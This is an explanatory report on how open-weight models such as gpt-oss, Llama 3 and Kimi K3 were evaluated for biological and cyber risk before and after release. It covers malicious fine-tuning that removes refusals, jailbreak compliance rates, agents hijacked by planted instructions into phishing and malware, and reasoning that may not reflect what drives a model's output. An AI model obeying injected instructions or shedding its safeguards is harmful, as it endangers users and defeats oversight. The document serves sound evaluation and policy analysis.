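For cybersecurity, OpenAI trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a program or decodes a message to recover a hidden piece of text. The model could use a command line and a browser, but OpenAI blocked websites that contained the solutions. Scores on a separate set of professional-level challenges rose by less than the margin of error. In the model card, OpenAI reported that the fine-tuned version scored three percentage points below o3.

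The harder test used five cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an attacker has to find several weaknesses and exploit them in sequence. OpenAI rated four of them easy and one medium. Every model, including o3 and the fine-tuned gpt-oss, scored 0 per cent unaided. Wallace and colleagues imply that models had some success when OpenAI supplied a rough plan of attack, but the model card reports that none solved any scenario even with hints.

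Fine-tuning had helped in biology mostly by ending refusals and improving the use of the browser, but neither mattered much in the cyber tasks. The original gpt-oss never refused them, and the fine-tuned version did not try to browse in 74 per cent of cases. Browsing produced useful information only 4 per cent of the time. The model more often failed for reasons such as wasting time on slow commands, guessing, or abandoning a promising approach too early.

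Real attackers can keep trying, so the researchers estimated how much repeated attempts would help. If k attempts are independent and each has a chance p of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model's attempts are not independent because it tends to repeat its mistakes. The researchers therefore replaced k with k^α, where an α below 1 reduces the benefit of each extra attempt, and fitted the curve to their results. They estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75 per cent of the professional set. An attacker searching public code for flaws on a private computer could make that many attempts, but one attacking a live company network would probably set off an alarm first.

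### What the tests could have missed

Wallace and colleagues list several reasons why a real attacker might do better than their worst-case estimate. Their training sets were small and patchy, with plenty of cryptography puzzles but no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. They gave the model fairly simple tools, although other researchers have had better results by dividing a task among several AI agents. They also did not combine gpt-oss with other models.

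The comparison with rival models probably overstated how much releasing gpt-oss would add to the worst harm people could already do with open models. OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss to make it more capable of harm but didn't do the same to the other open-weight models, because it lacked the capacity to fine-tune every one. It also gave gpt-oss a browser, which the three main rivals lacked in the internal tests. To estimate what browsing might add, the researchers included Perplexity Deep Research, a commercial search product apparently built on DeepSeek R1, but the main comparison still gave gpt-oss an advantage.

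Some results were also too noisy to distinguish similar models, with margins of error several percentage points wide. Most of the biology tests used harmless questions as stand-ins for dangerous work.

The researchers measured marginal risk only by test scores, but acknowledged that ease of use might matter too. Leaving out ease of use is a substantial omission for gpt-oss, because DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2 are several times larger and need far more hardware. If two models have the same biology score but only one can run on a single processor, that one poses more risk because more people can run and modify it.

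### The outside review of the method

OpenAI asked for outside reviews of its MFT method from METR, SecureBio and Daniel Kang. SecureBio is a non-profit that works on risks from biotechnology, and Kang is a computer scientist who has studied how AI agents exploit software flaws. According to OpenAI, the reviewers received an early draft of the paper and unpublished details of the training data and tests, and had a one-hour question session with the researchers.

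The draft contained preliminary results for o4-mini, because OpenAI had already tried MFT on that model. METR also received transcripts of tests run on o4-mini after the training. The reviewers were therefore judging a procedure, and METR did not test gpt-oss itself. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls this a methodology review. OpenAI took the reviewers' comments into account when it ran the gpt-oss experiments.

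The reviewers made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that reviewers marked highly urgent. Some changes only clarified the paper, but others affected the tests. OpenAI added training data on finding errors in laboratory procedures, replaced an outdated virology test and introduced a troubleshooting test whose answers were not online. It also tried a more elaborate set-up for the cyber tasks, in which the model proposed several next steps and chose the best.

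OpenAI rejected three urgent recommendations:

- **Use that set-up in all the tests.** OpenAI expected little further gain.
- **Stop using ProtocolQA to decide whether a model is High.** A reviewer considered it an imperfect measure of real laboratory troubleshooting, but OpenAI thought that dropping it would leave a major gap.
- **Test whether open models could fill in where closed ones refuse.** The idea was to combine their answers and see how much an attacker gained. OpenAI replied that its closed models already answered nearly all the harmless stand-in questions, so the result would reveal little about real malicious tasks.

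METR made 17 recommendations and writes that OpenAI reported adopting nine of them. But METR's table adds up to eight: five of seven on elicitation (getting a model to show its full capability), two of six on additional tests, one of three requests for information, and zero of one on safeguards. The ninth may be a recommendation that METR described as partly addressed but counted as zero. In the model card, the figure of nine refers to the urgent recommendations from all the reviewers together.

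### What METR could not examine

OpenAI limited the reviewers to recommendations that concerned elicitation or additional tests, bore on catastrophic risk, and could be carried out within 14 business days using data that OpenAI could obtain. These limits allowed for a new benchmark or another round of training, but hardly for a large study with human volunteers. An earlier version of the terms had also invited suggestions about safeguards.

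METR was not asked whether OpenAI should release the weights, and it did not attempt an overall assessment of the model. It also did not consider attackers with more resources than OpenAI had assumed. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains gpt-oss extensively for its own work and then publishes the new weights. Even if the start-up meant no harm, somebody else could then download a model much better at biology than any model OpenAI tested.

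METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and had to submit its account to OpenAI for approval. METR says this did not change its conclusions, but that it made one material edit. It removed a mention of differences between the early draft and the published paper at the request of OpenAI, which considers its drafts confidential. The mention was in METR's discussion of how OpenAI decides that a model is High, which was also the subject of METR's main unresolved complaint.

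### The unpublished thresholds

OpenAI defines High in words, but its tests produce percentages. METR asked for clear criteria connecting the two, such as which expert baselines a model would have to beat. OpenAI replied in the paper that it uses a "holistic process" that takes account of test results, likely attackers, safeguards and other factors.

When METR raised the point again after publication, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biological and chemical capability. Pre-registering a threshold means setting it before seeing the results, so that it can't be adjusted to fit them. But OpenAI did not share the thresholds, the reasons for them or how it had registered them, so METR could not confirm that they had been set in advance or that gpt-oss had stayed below them.

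The problem is clearest with ProtocolQA. According to METR, o3 had beaten the expert baseline on all of OpenAI's four biology tests but ProtocolQA. OpenAI still classed o3 as below High, so three out of four was evidently not enough. OpenAI might have classed a model that also beat the experts on ProtocolQA as High, or it might have pointed to some other weakness. Because this one test could decide the classification, METR considered it especially important and made several recommendations about it. METR also wanted OpenAI to explain why the test belonged in the assessment. OpenAI answered that ProtocolQA measured the ability to detect errors, which its other tests did not measure.

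METR would prefer that developers publish their thresholds and keep them the same from one release to the next. It accepts that this is difficult when new tests keep appearing. As a compromise, a developer could update the thresholds regularly if it showed each update to the public or to outside reviewers before running the tests. This would not require OpenAI to publish dangerous biological details, since a threshold can be as simple as a required score.

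### SecureBio's hands-on tests

SecureBio also tested gpt-oss-120b itself, including the dangerous version that OpenAI had fine-tuned for biology. In its review, METR did not get to see how that version behaved.

SecureBio and OpenAI ran four automated tests of biological knowledge, covering molecular biology, virology, human pathogens and questions that only a few specialists can answer. On average, the fine-tuned gpt-oss performed about as well as o3 and scored roughly 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing. SecureBio also gave the model longer biological design problems and agentic tasks, and its staff red-teamed the model by hand. In the model card, OpenAI summarises the model's overall performance as generally above DeepSeek R1-0528 but below o3 in reliability and depth.

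The gap of 3 to 5 points is hard to interpret. SecureBio compared a gpt-oss that OpenAI had trained for biology with a DeepSeek model that had no such training, so giving DeepSeek the same training might have closed the gap. OpenAI also had some doubts about DeepSeek's browsing set-up, which may have lowered its score. But a small lead in average score can hide a larger one on a step that attackers find difficult. The model card does not state how long SecureBio had for its tests, and gives few details of what its red-teamers tried.

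### Two rival models arrive during the review

OpenAI initially used DeepSeek R1-0528 as its main comparison for marginal risk because it was the most capable open-weight model available. Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out after SecureBio had finished its analysis. OpenAI added them to its internal comparisons and found them competitive with the fine-tuned gpt-oss on biology.

SecureBio had found gpt-oss somewhat ahead of the best open model it tested. Adding newer open models to the comparison changed the assessment of marginal risk, and OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss did not significantly advance what open models could do in biology. The independent evidence covered only the older comparison, so this conclusion relied on evidence from OpenAI, which wanted to release the model.

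OpenAI had good reason to include the new models, since anyone could already download them. But gpt-oss was still as capable as before, and its answers would have been just as useful to an attacker. Its marginal risk fell because two other companies had published their models' weights, a decision OpenAI did not control.

### Marginal and absolute risk in the decision

Wallace and colleagues write that OpenAI gave marginal risk more weight for gpt-oss than for its earlier releases because it would have no meaningful way to intervene after release. That reasoning is open to question, because a developer that cannot withdraw a model has just as much reason to worry about the total harm the model could do as about the harm it adds.

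OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the MFT results and concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High in biology or cyber even after the additional training. OpenAI used this absolute test as a limit, and treated marginal risk, measured by comparison with other open models, as a further argument for release. Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological capability to what open models already offered. According to the 2025 abstract of *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, the results contributed to the decision to release the model. The later conference version replaces that sentence with a judgement that the "net new harm" was limited.

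The researchers themselves warned against looking only at marginal risk, because a series of open releases could gradually reach a dangerous level without a large jump in any one release. If each new model scored 4 points higher on a biology test than the best open model before it, every developer could truthfully report a small increase, yet after ten releases the best open model would score 40 points higher. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) give the same warning in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* and recommend that developers periodically review the cumulative change.

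By November 2026, gpt-oss had become part of the baseline. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares the company's new open-weight model with 12 others, including gpt-oss-120b. On a test of practical knowledge about human pathogens, Beam came first with 61 per cent, but four other models were within about a point of it, so by a marginal standard Beam added almost nothing. Yet all 13 models scored at least 48 per cent, while 31 per cent is enough to beat the median expert answering questions in their own field. A developer can therefore report that its model adds little when the baseline is already high, though the test does not show that a novice could use any of these models to make a weapon.

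### Whether later developers repeated the method

Among the open-weight releases of 2026, Thinking Machines came closest to repeating OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss. The American AI company, led by Mira Murati, published Inkling, a model with 975 billion weights, on 15 July. Its *Inkling Model Card* (2026) describes testing "refusal-suppressed variants" to estimate what the model could do without its safeguards. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* explains that the company fine-tuned Inkling and a smaller version to comply with harmful requests, then tested them on weapons and cyber tasks. The company reports that the fine-tuned models gave no new uplift and remained comparable to existing open models.

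This covers the first stage of OpenAI's method. Thinking Machines calls it a study of worst-case capabilities, but does not describe further training to improve the model at biology or hacking. The omission may not matter much if Inkling behaves like gpt-oss, whose biology scores rose largely because it stopped refusing and used the browser better. However, that result comes from a single model, and Inkling is much larger.

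Thinking Machines made more use of outside testers, giving four organisations early access to Inkling itself. FAR.AI examined weapons and cyber capabilities, Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage, and Scale AI and Handshake AI covered other kinds of misuse and harm to vulnerable users.

By contrast, Reflection AI's accounts of its biological, chemical and cyber tests of Beam do not describe a maliciously fine-tuned version. Beam refused 64.6 per cent of high-risk requests on a biological safety test, the second-best result of the 13 models, but an attacker could train those refusals away. Refusals probably had little effect on Beam's scores on the knowledge tests. In the one knowledge test for which Reflection reported refusals separately, Beam declined fewer than 5 per cent of the questions.

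In Reflection's uplift study, 20 people without a science background had five hours to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3. The Beam group's average score was 0.4 and the Kimi group's was 6.6, but nine Beam users and eight Kimi users scored zero, and one person earned about 85 per cent of the Kimi group's points. Reflection acknowledged that the study was too small for a statistically significant result. It also did not describe removing Beam's refusals for the study, so the Beam group's low scores may partly reflect safeguards that a real attacker would remove.

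The method has gained support as a standard, though developers have not widely adopted it. Tse and colleagues wrote their framework for Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, and Z.AI, the Chinese developer of the GLM models. They call worst-case tests under adversarial fine-tuning "a necessary step for open-weight release". They say that Z.AI completed safety evaluations before publishing the weights of GLM-5.3, but not whether these included such a test.

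### Llama 3, Llama 4 and gpt-oss compared

The table sets OpenAI's review beside Meta's. Here too, "not disclosed" does not mean "not done".

| | Llama 3 405B | Llama 4 | gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who looked | Meta's staff and unnamed outside experts | Meta's staff and unnamed experts; outside organisations not disclosed | OpenAI's staff; METR, SecureBio and Daniel Kang reviewed the method; SecureBio also tested the model |
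| At which version | Without safety tuning in the phishing test; not disclosed for the weapons study | Not disclosed | The ordinary model, a version without refusals, and versions trained for biology and cyber; the method reviewers began with results for o4-mini |
| With what access and time | One hour with the model for each hacking volunteer and six hours for each weapons-study team; outside experts' terms not disclosed | Not disclosed | A draft, unpublished details and a one-hour session for the method reviewers, whose proposals had to fit within 14 business days; SecureBio had the fine-tuned model, for a period not disclosed |
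| What was published | Detailed methods and many results, but no team numbers or scores for the weapons study | A short description of the tests, without risk results | The MFT method in outline, test results and a summary of the recommendations, but not the thresholds for High; METR's account, after OpenAI's approval |
| Who could stop the release | Meta | Meta's leadership | OpenAI; the outside reviewers had no veto |

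## Government testing of open-weight models before and after release

OpenAI chose the people who reviewed gpt-oss, and none of them could stop its release. Developers don't choose government testers, but the testers still need a developer's cooperation to get access to a model before release. The two main institutes are the British AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of the Commerce Department. Most of their published work on open-weight models concerns models that anyone could already download.

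### How the institutes obtain models

A developer can give an institute private access before release. Otherwise, the institute can wait until the model is available online and use it much as a customer would, or wait for the weights and run the model on its own machines. The institute doesn't need permission if it waits, but by then other people have access to the model too.

UK AISI has tested advanced models since November 2023 in areas critical to national security and public safety, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Its cyber tests include short tasks that each need a particular skill, and cyber ranges like those OpenAI used for gpt-oss. CAISI tests models on hacking, software engineering, science and mathematics, and has measured political censorship in Chinese models.

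Neither institute can make a developer hand over a model or delay a release. In September 2026, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to UK AISI, according to a Financial Times report described in The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Comparable US organisations got access. The British government replied that it still worked closely with Anthropic and that UK AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before that model was released days earlier. Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, argued that an institute that relies on volunteers "has no teeth".

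The public often cannot find out which models an institute has seen. In January 2026, a member of the British Parliament noted in a written question that Google DeepMind had given UK AISI early access to Gemini 3, and asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had done the same with their latest models. The minister replied in the written answer *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2026) that the government gives no "running commentary" on the models it is testing or can access, because of commercial and security sensitivities. He added that the institute aims to publish results where it can.

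Governments have other powers over models on a company's servers. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. Anthropic could not check each user's nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). An order like this could not have disabled copies of published weights.

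### The 2024 dispute over Meta and the British institute

In April 2024, the month Meta published its first Llama 3 models, Politico, citing four people close to the matter, reported that neither Meta nor OpenAI had given the British institute early access to its next batch of models. Politico presented this as a setback for Prime Minister Rishi Sunak, who at the AI Safety Summit in November 2023 had announced an understanding with leading companies about pre-release testing.

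Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, defended the lack of British testing of Llama 3 by telling Politico that companies could not be "jumping through hoops" in every jurisdiction. He said Meta's main relationship was with the US AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called, but his quoted reply does not establish that the American institute had tested the model either. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico that pre-release testing was "a nice idea but very difficult to implement".

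Critics later questioned whether the companies had broken any promise. News reports about the summit did not link to an agreement. The published summary of the discussion contained no clear commitment to give the British institute future models, and may have been worded to avoid one. These doubts weaken the accusation of bad faith, but they do not contradict Politico's report that Meta had not given access. If Meta had promised nothing, the institute had even less assurance of access than the government had suggested.

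### What is known about Llama 4 and gpt-oss

Meta named no outside tester, government or otherwise, in its published account of Llama 4. The parliamentary question of January 2026 would have covered Llama 4, then Meta's most recent major language model, but Narayan neither confirmed nor denied that UK AISI had seen it. It is therefore unclear whether either institute tested Llama 4 before its release.

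OpenAI did not list a government institute among its outside reviewers for gpt-oss, so it is unclear whether one had private access. CAISI tested gpt-oss after release, as one of four American models in its first evaluation of DeepSeek. NIST published that evaluation, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, on 30 September 2025, eight weeks after OpenAI published the weights.

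CAISI included scores for gpt-oss in a later report on Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, gpt-oss solved 49.5 per cent and OpenAI's closed GPT-5 solved 73.5 per cent. On CVE-Bench, another cybersecurity test, gpt-oss scored 42.2 per cent and GPT-5 scored 65.6 per cent. These results came too late to inform the release of gpt-oss, and CAISI did not report testing a version fine-tuned for attacks.

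### The American framework of August 2026

President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June 2026 that gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to create a classified way of measuring advanced AI models' cyber capabilities. The agencies also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model" and design a voluntary process for reviewing such models (McDermott, *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, 2026). The order specifies that the review process is not a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" (Forlini, *White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, 2026).

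The administration finished the framework by its deadline, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). On 4 August it briefed companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia at the White House. It did not publish the text, so most of what the public knows about the framework comes from people who were briefed.

According to those people, a developer can submit a model for up to 30 days before release. The developer keeps the model in a high-security environment, limits its own employees' access and logs everyone who uses it. Officials from several agencies review the model, and they prefer one that is nearly ready for release to an early version. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reported that a covered model must be closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but that the framework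 does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk".

U.S. open-weight models are exempt from the White House's voluntary review process. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026), in the Wall Street Journal, reported that the process would probably affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google most, and that Meta and SpaceX might not have to take part. Executives told the newspaper that bypassing a voluntary review would be risky, especially if safety concerns emerged later. Open-weight developers outside the framework do not face that pressure. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that some companies working with open weights do not know whether they could submit a model.

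The exemption may not last. Mitchell (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* that officials told companies at the briefing they were considering extending the framework to open-weight models. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), which summarises American coverage, adds that an exempt model might later face review if its capabilities jumped. Such a review would work only if officials learned of the jump before the developer published the weights.

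### Reasons for the exemption, and objections to it

Because the text is secret, most explanations of the exemption come from reporters and outside experts. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) describes the administration as trying to limit security risks without regulating so heavily that the United States loses the technology race to China. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* suggests that the administration may want more American open models after recent attention to Chinese ones. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Axios that the administration seemed more afraid of "a closed AI oligopoly" than of Chinese competition.

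Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist at Monument Advocacy, gave a more practical explanation in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). He said the framework relies on companies that want to cooperate with the US government, so it was never suitable for Chinese models such as Kimi K3 or Qwen. This explains why the framework would not reach Moonshot or Alibaba, but not why it exempts Meta, Nvidia and other American developers, which could cooperate as easily as OpenAI does.

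The better defence of the exemption is that few American open-weight models would have met the threshold anyway, because they were less capable than the best closed ones. If so, the exemption spares developers very little now. It will start to matter when an open-weight model is capable enough to be covered, which is also when a review would be most useful. Nobody can recall published weights, so the 30 days before release may be officials' only chance to keep a dangerous model out of circulation.

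Some open-weight developers dislike the exemption because they worry that customers will prefer closed models that look "government-approved", Nolan reports. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House adviser, told Axios that the policy could also give Chinese open-source companies a boost. Both objections suggest that the exemption could hurt open-weight developers as well as help them, but neither means that a secret review would make open models safer.

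Critics with very different politics objected to the secrecy. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called it "baffling". Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute accepted that the government might need to classify the benchmark, but saw no good reason to hide how the programme works. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute feared the administration was in effect creating a licensing system. The administration's defenders cited national security and noted that the document was still changing.

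In September, more than 25 organisations asked the White House to publish the framework. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that officials had largely left smaller and open-source developers out of the preview. CBS News confirmed on 10 September that the text was still unpublished (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026), and it appears to have remained so in early December.

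### CAISI's tests of Chinese open-weight models

CAISI has published more about Chinese open-weight models than about any American one. The administration's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate the Chinese models, and it can do so without their developers' permission because it can download the weights.

| Model | When the weights came out | CAISI's report | Main findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | January, May and August 2025 | 30 September 2025 | The best US model solved over 20% more cyber and software tasks than V3.1; R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, against 8% for US models |
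| Kimi K2 Thinking | 6 November 2025 | 12 December 2025 | 40.0% on Cybench, against 73.5% for GPT-5; highly censored in Chinese |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | 1 May 2026 | About eight months behind the best US models; 32% on hard hacking challenges, against 71% for GPT-5.5 |
| Kimi K3 | Due by 27 July 2026, after a hosted launch on 16 July | 23 July 2026, with UK AISI | 32% on exploit development; completed a simulated network attack in one of ten attempts |

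CAISI became much faster at reporting on new models. Its first report appeared eight months after the release of DeepSeek R1, by which time downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000 per cent. It published its report on Kimi K2 Thinking 36 days after release, and its report on DeepSeek V4 Pro within weeks.

The 2025 DeepSeek report shows how post-release testing can help users. CAISI built software agents on the models and planted malicious instructions for them to encounter. Agents based on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times as likely to follow these instructions as agents based on leading US models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and ran malware. A company that reads the report can choose another model or add protection, even though the original weights remain available. The jailbreak result is less useful against deliberate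 misuse, since someone with the weights can remove the refusals.

CAISI also checked DeepSeek's claims about V4 Pro. DeepSeek's own results put the model level with American ones released about two months earlier. CAISI (2026) found it closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI had chosen its tests before seeing the results and included some private ones, whose answers DeepSeek could not have trained on. It also reproduced DeepSeek's score on a public science test to make sure it was running the model correctly.

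CAISI combines tests with a method from educational measurement, item response theory, which treats each model as a student and each task as an exam question. If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the estimated chance of success is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

When a model's ability equals a task's difficulty, its chance of solving the task is one half. CAISI fits the ability (θ) and difficulty (δ) values to all the results at once, so solving a task that most models fail counts as evidence of greater ability. It then converts the abilities to a scale on which every 200 points triple the odds of success. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds on a typical task are more than ten times as high. A single score is convenient for measuring how far a model lags, but it can hide how capable the model is in a particular dangerous area. V4 Pro nearly matched GPT-5.5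 in mathematics but was far behind in hacking.

In its report on Kimi K2 Thinking, CAISI also found that the model had less than 5 per cent as many downloads in its first month as gpt-oss had in its first month. Release dates alone are therefore a poor guide to how many copies are in circulation by the time a report appears.

### Kimi K3 and the eleven days before its weights

Moonshot offered Kimi K3 online on 16 July 2026 and promised the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI tested the hosted version and reported their results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), four days before the weights were due. Hosted access limited which tests they could run, so they estimated the model's overall cyber ability from a single benchmark.

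That benchmark, ExploitBench, has 41 tasks based on real flaws in the software that runs code inside the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent. The leading US models averaged 76.2 per cent, according to *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). The most serious outcome in the test is making the target run any code the attacker likes. Kimi K3 never managed this, while the leading US models did so on an average of 20 tasks.

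The institutes also used a cyber range called The Last Ones, a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete the 32-step attack. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the best US models, but it completed the whole attack once in ten attempts. With so few attempts, its true success rate could be anywhere from under 1 per cent to about 45 per cent. The range has no active defenders, so the result applies to small, weakly protected networks that an attacker has already entered.

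The comparison with American models understates how useful Kimi K3 might be to a criminal. The testers switched off the closed models' safeguards to measure their full ability, but ordinary customers cannot do that. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. A criminal using the public versions would be choosing between a weaker model that helps and a stronger one that may refuse.

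Moonshot later published the weights under a custom licence, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. The institutes had not needed early access to produce evidence before the weights were published, because Moonshot had launched the hosted service first. They had no power to make Moonshot delay publication, and the assessment did not recommend a delay.

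### From four to seven months behind

UK AISI measures how long open-weight models take to match the hacking ability of closed ones, because defenders can use that time to prepare. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) put the lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. GLM-5.2, published in June, performed about as well on short tasks as a Claude model from February, but on the longer cyber ranges it was closer to one from November 2025.

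Open-weight models were also much cheaper to run. At the developers' advertised prices, one long attempt at The Last Ones cost about $85 with the Claude models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. For the price of one Claude attempt, an attacker could make about 70 with V4 Pro, although V4 Pro made less progress on average.

UK AISI acknowledged that it had probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly, because it did not try to get their best performance. When V4 Pro refused a task, the testers just asked again. Neither UK AISI nor CAISI describes fine-tuning these models for attacks, which OpenAI did with gpt-oss. The reports measure what a criminal could do with a model as downloaded, and a well-funded group might do more. They also contain no results on biological weapons.

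By December 2026, the capability at issue was more serious. UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes tests on three new cyber ranges with stronger defences. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 on those ranges, though neither model completed UK AISI's hardest range. Moonshot had launched Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and published its weights in November, so people anywhere could download it. In June, the Commerce Department had restricted the export of Mythos 5 and one other model, and Washington considered Mythos 5 too sensitive for foreigners to use without a licence.

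The institutes' reports may not help organisations that don't know which models they use. In November, a joint report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and its partners found that American businesses widely use Chinese open-weight models and that much of this use is hard to track. It also warned that ordinary evaluations may miss differences in how the models behave.

### Legal duties before release

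The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them, including through adversarial testing, and to assess and reduce serious risks. The Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, and the European Commission can add other models to this group. Open-source models are exempt from some of the Act's paperwork unless they carry systemic risk.

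Meta used about 3.8 × 10^25 calculations to train Llama 3.1 405B, well above the EU threshold. gpt-oss-120b probably falls below it. OpenAI's 2.1 million processor-hours come to about 7.6 × 10^24 calculations even if every processor ran constantly at 10^15 calculations a second, a typical top speed for the chips it used. EU law may therefore not have required OpenAI to test gpt-oss-120b, the model on which it tried malicious fine-tuning, for systemic risk.

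The Act does not require developers to get official approval before releasing a model. Under a voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI signed and Meta declined to sign, developers should finish their risk assessment before release and generally involve independent evaluators. In August 2026, the Commission gained powers under the Act to fine developers and to order them to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A recall order could remove an open-weight model from the developer's page and from European companies' products, but not from private computers.

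In early December 2026, the US Congress had three main proposals for regulating AI, none of them law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. The FRONTIER Act would put oversight of frontier AI in a civilian-led federal framework, according to Nolan. Representative Lori Trahan, a co-sponsor, has argued that this oversight belongs in a civilian agency where the public can question it.

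The MONITOR Act's approval requirement would be the biggest change for open-weight models, if the Act's definition of an advanced model covers them and approval is required before the weights are public. It would give an American regulator the power to block a release, which UK AISI, CAISI and OpenAI's reviewers all lacked, but it would not stop Moonshot from publishing its next model in Beijing.

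## What outsiders found after release, and how quickly

Outsiders made some findings about Llama 3, Llama 4 and gpt-oss within days or weeks of release. A copy of Llama 3 70B with its refusals removed was online after 20 days. Within two days of Llama 4's release, testers had noticed that the downloaded model did not perform like the one on a popular leaderboard. Other findings took more than a year because they relied on methods that were not public when the model came out.

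### What researchers can do with the weights

Researchers with a model's weights can record the calculations behind its answers. As the model reads a prompt, each layer of calculations produces numbers, called activations, that feed into the next layer. Researchers can train a probe, a simple classifier, to predict the model's behaviour from these activations. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) describes probes that predicted what gpt-oss-20b would finally do in tests of tool use, such as whether it would call an outside program. Their predictions were good before the model had written any reasoning, worse in the early part of the reasoning, and then better again.

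This result is a reason for developers not to rely too heavily on a model's written reasoning, which they often read for signs of trouble. If the outcome is largely fixed beforehand, the reasoning may not accurately describe what produced it. But the probes show only that the outcome was predictable, and an outcome that looks likely early on can still change.

Outsiders can also retrain a downloaded model. *Badllama 3* (Volkov, 2024) reports removing the safety training from Llama 3 8B in one minute on a single processor. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites researchers who removed a closed model's protections through the company's own fine-tuning service. However, the company can withdraw such a service, and removing protections is far cheaper when the weights are public.

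Finally, a downloaded model stays the same from one test to the next. *Quant Fever, Reasoning Blackholes, Schrodinger's Compliance, and More* (2025), a study of gpt-oss-20b, describes "reasoning blackholes", in which the model repeats itself instead of reaching an answer. Changing only the date in a prompt markedly changed the chance of causing one. The chance also depended on how many prompts the computer processed together, which users of a hosted service cannot control.

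### Llama 3: refusals removed for a few dollars

Meta published Llama 3 8B and 70B on 18 April 2024. According to Volkov, of the research organisation Palisade Research, somebody released a high-quality version of the 70B model that no longer refused harmful requests 20 days later. On 1 July, Volkov reported that standard fine-tuning could remove the refusals from the 8B model in five minutes, for less than 50 cents of rented computing, and from the 70B in 45 minutes, for less than $2.50. Newer methods took one minute for the 8B and 30 minutes for the 70B. On a free online service, the 8B took 30 minutes.

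The changes fit in a file of less than 100 megabytes, which other people can download and add to their own copies of Llama 3, so only one person has to do the work.

To check the result, Volkov tested the altered models on HarmBench, a public set of 510 harmful prompts, and measured the attack success rate, which is the share of prompts where a classifier judges that the model complied when it should have refused. The altered models scored about as high as the best known jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's refusals) and did almost as well as the originals on exam-style questions. Volkov acknowledges that the success rate counts attempts to answer regardless of quality, so a model could score well while writing nonsense. The harmful answers looked reasonable on inspection, but Volkov left measuring their quality for later.

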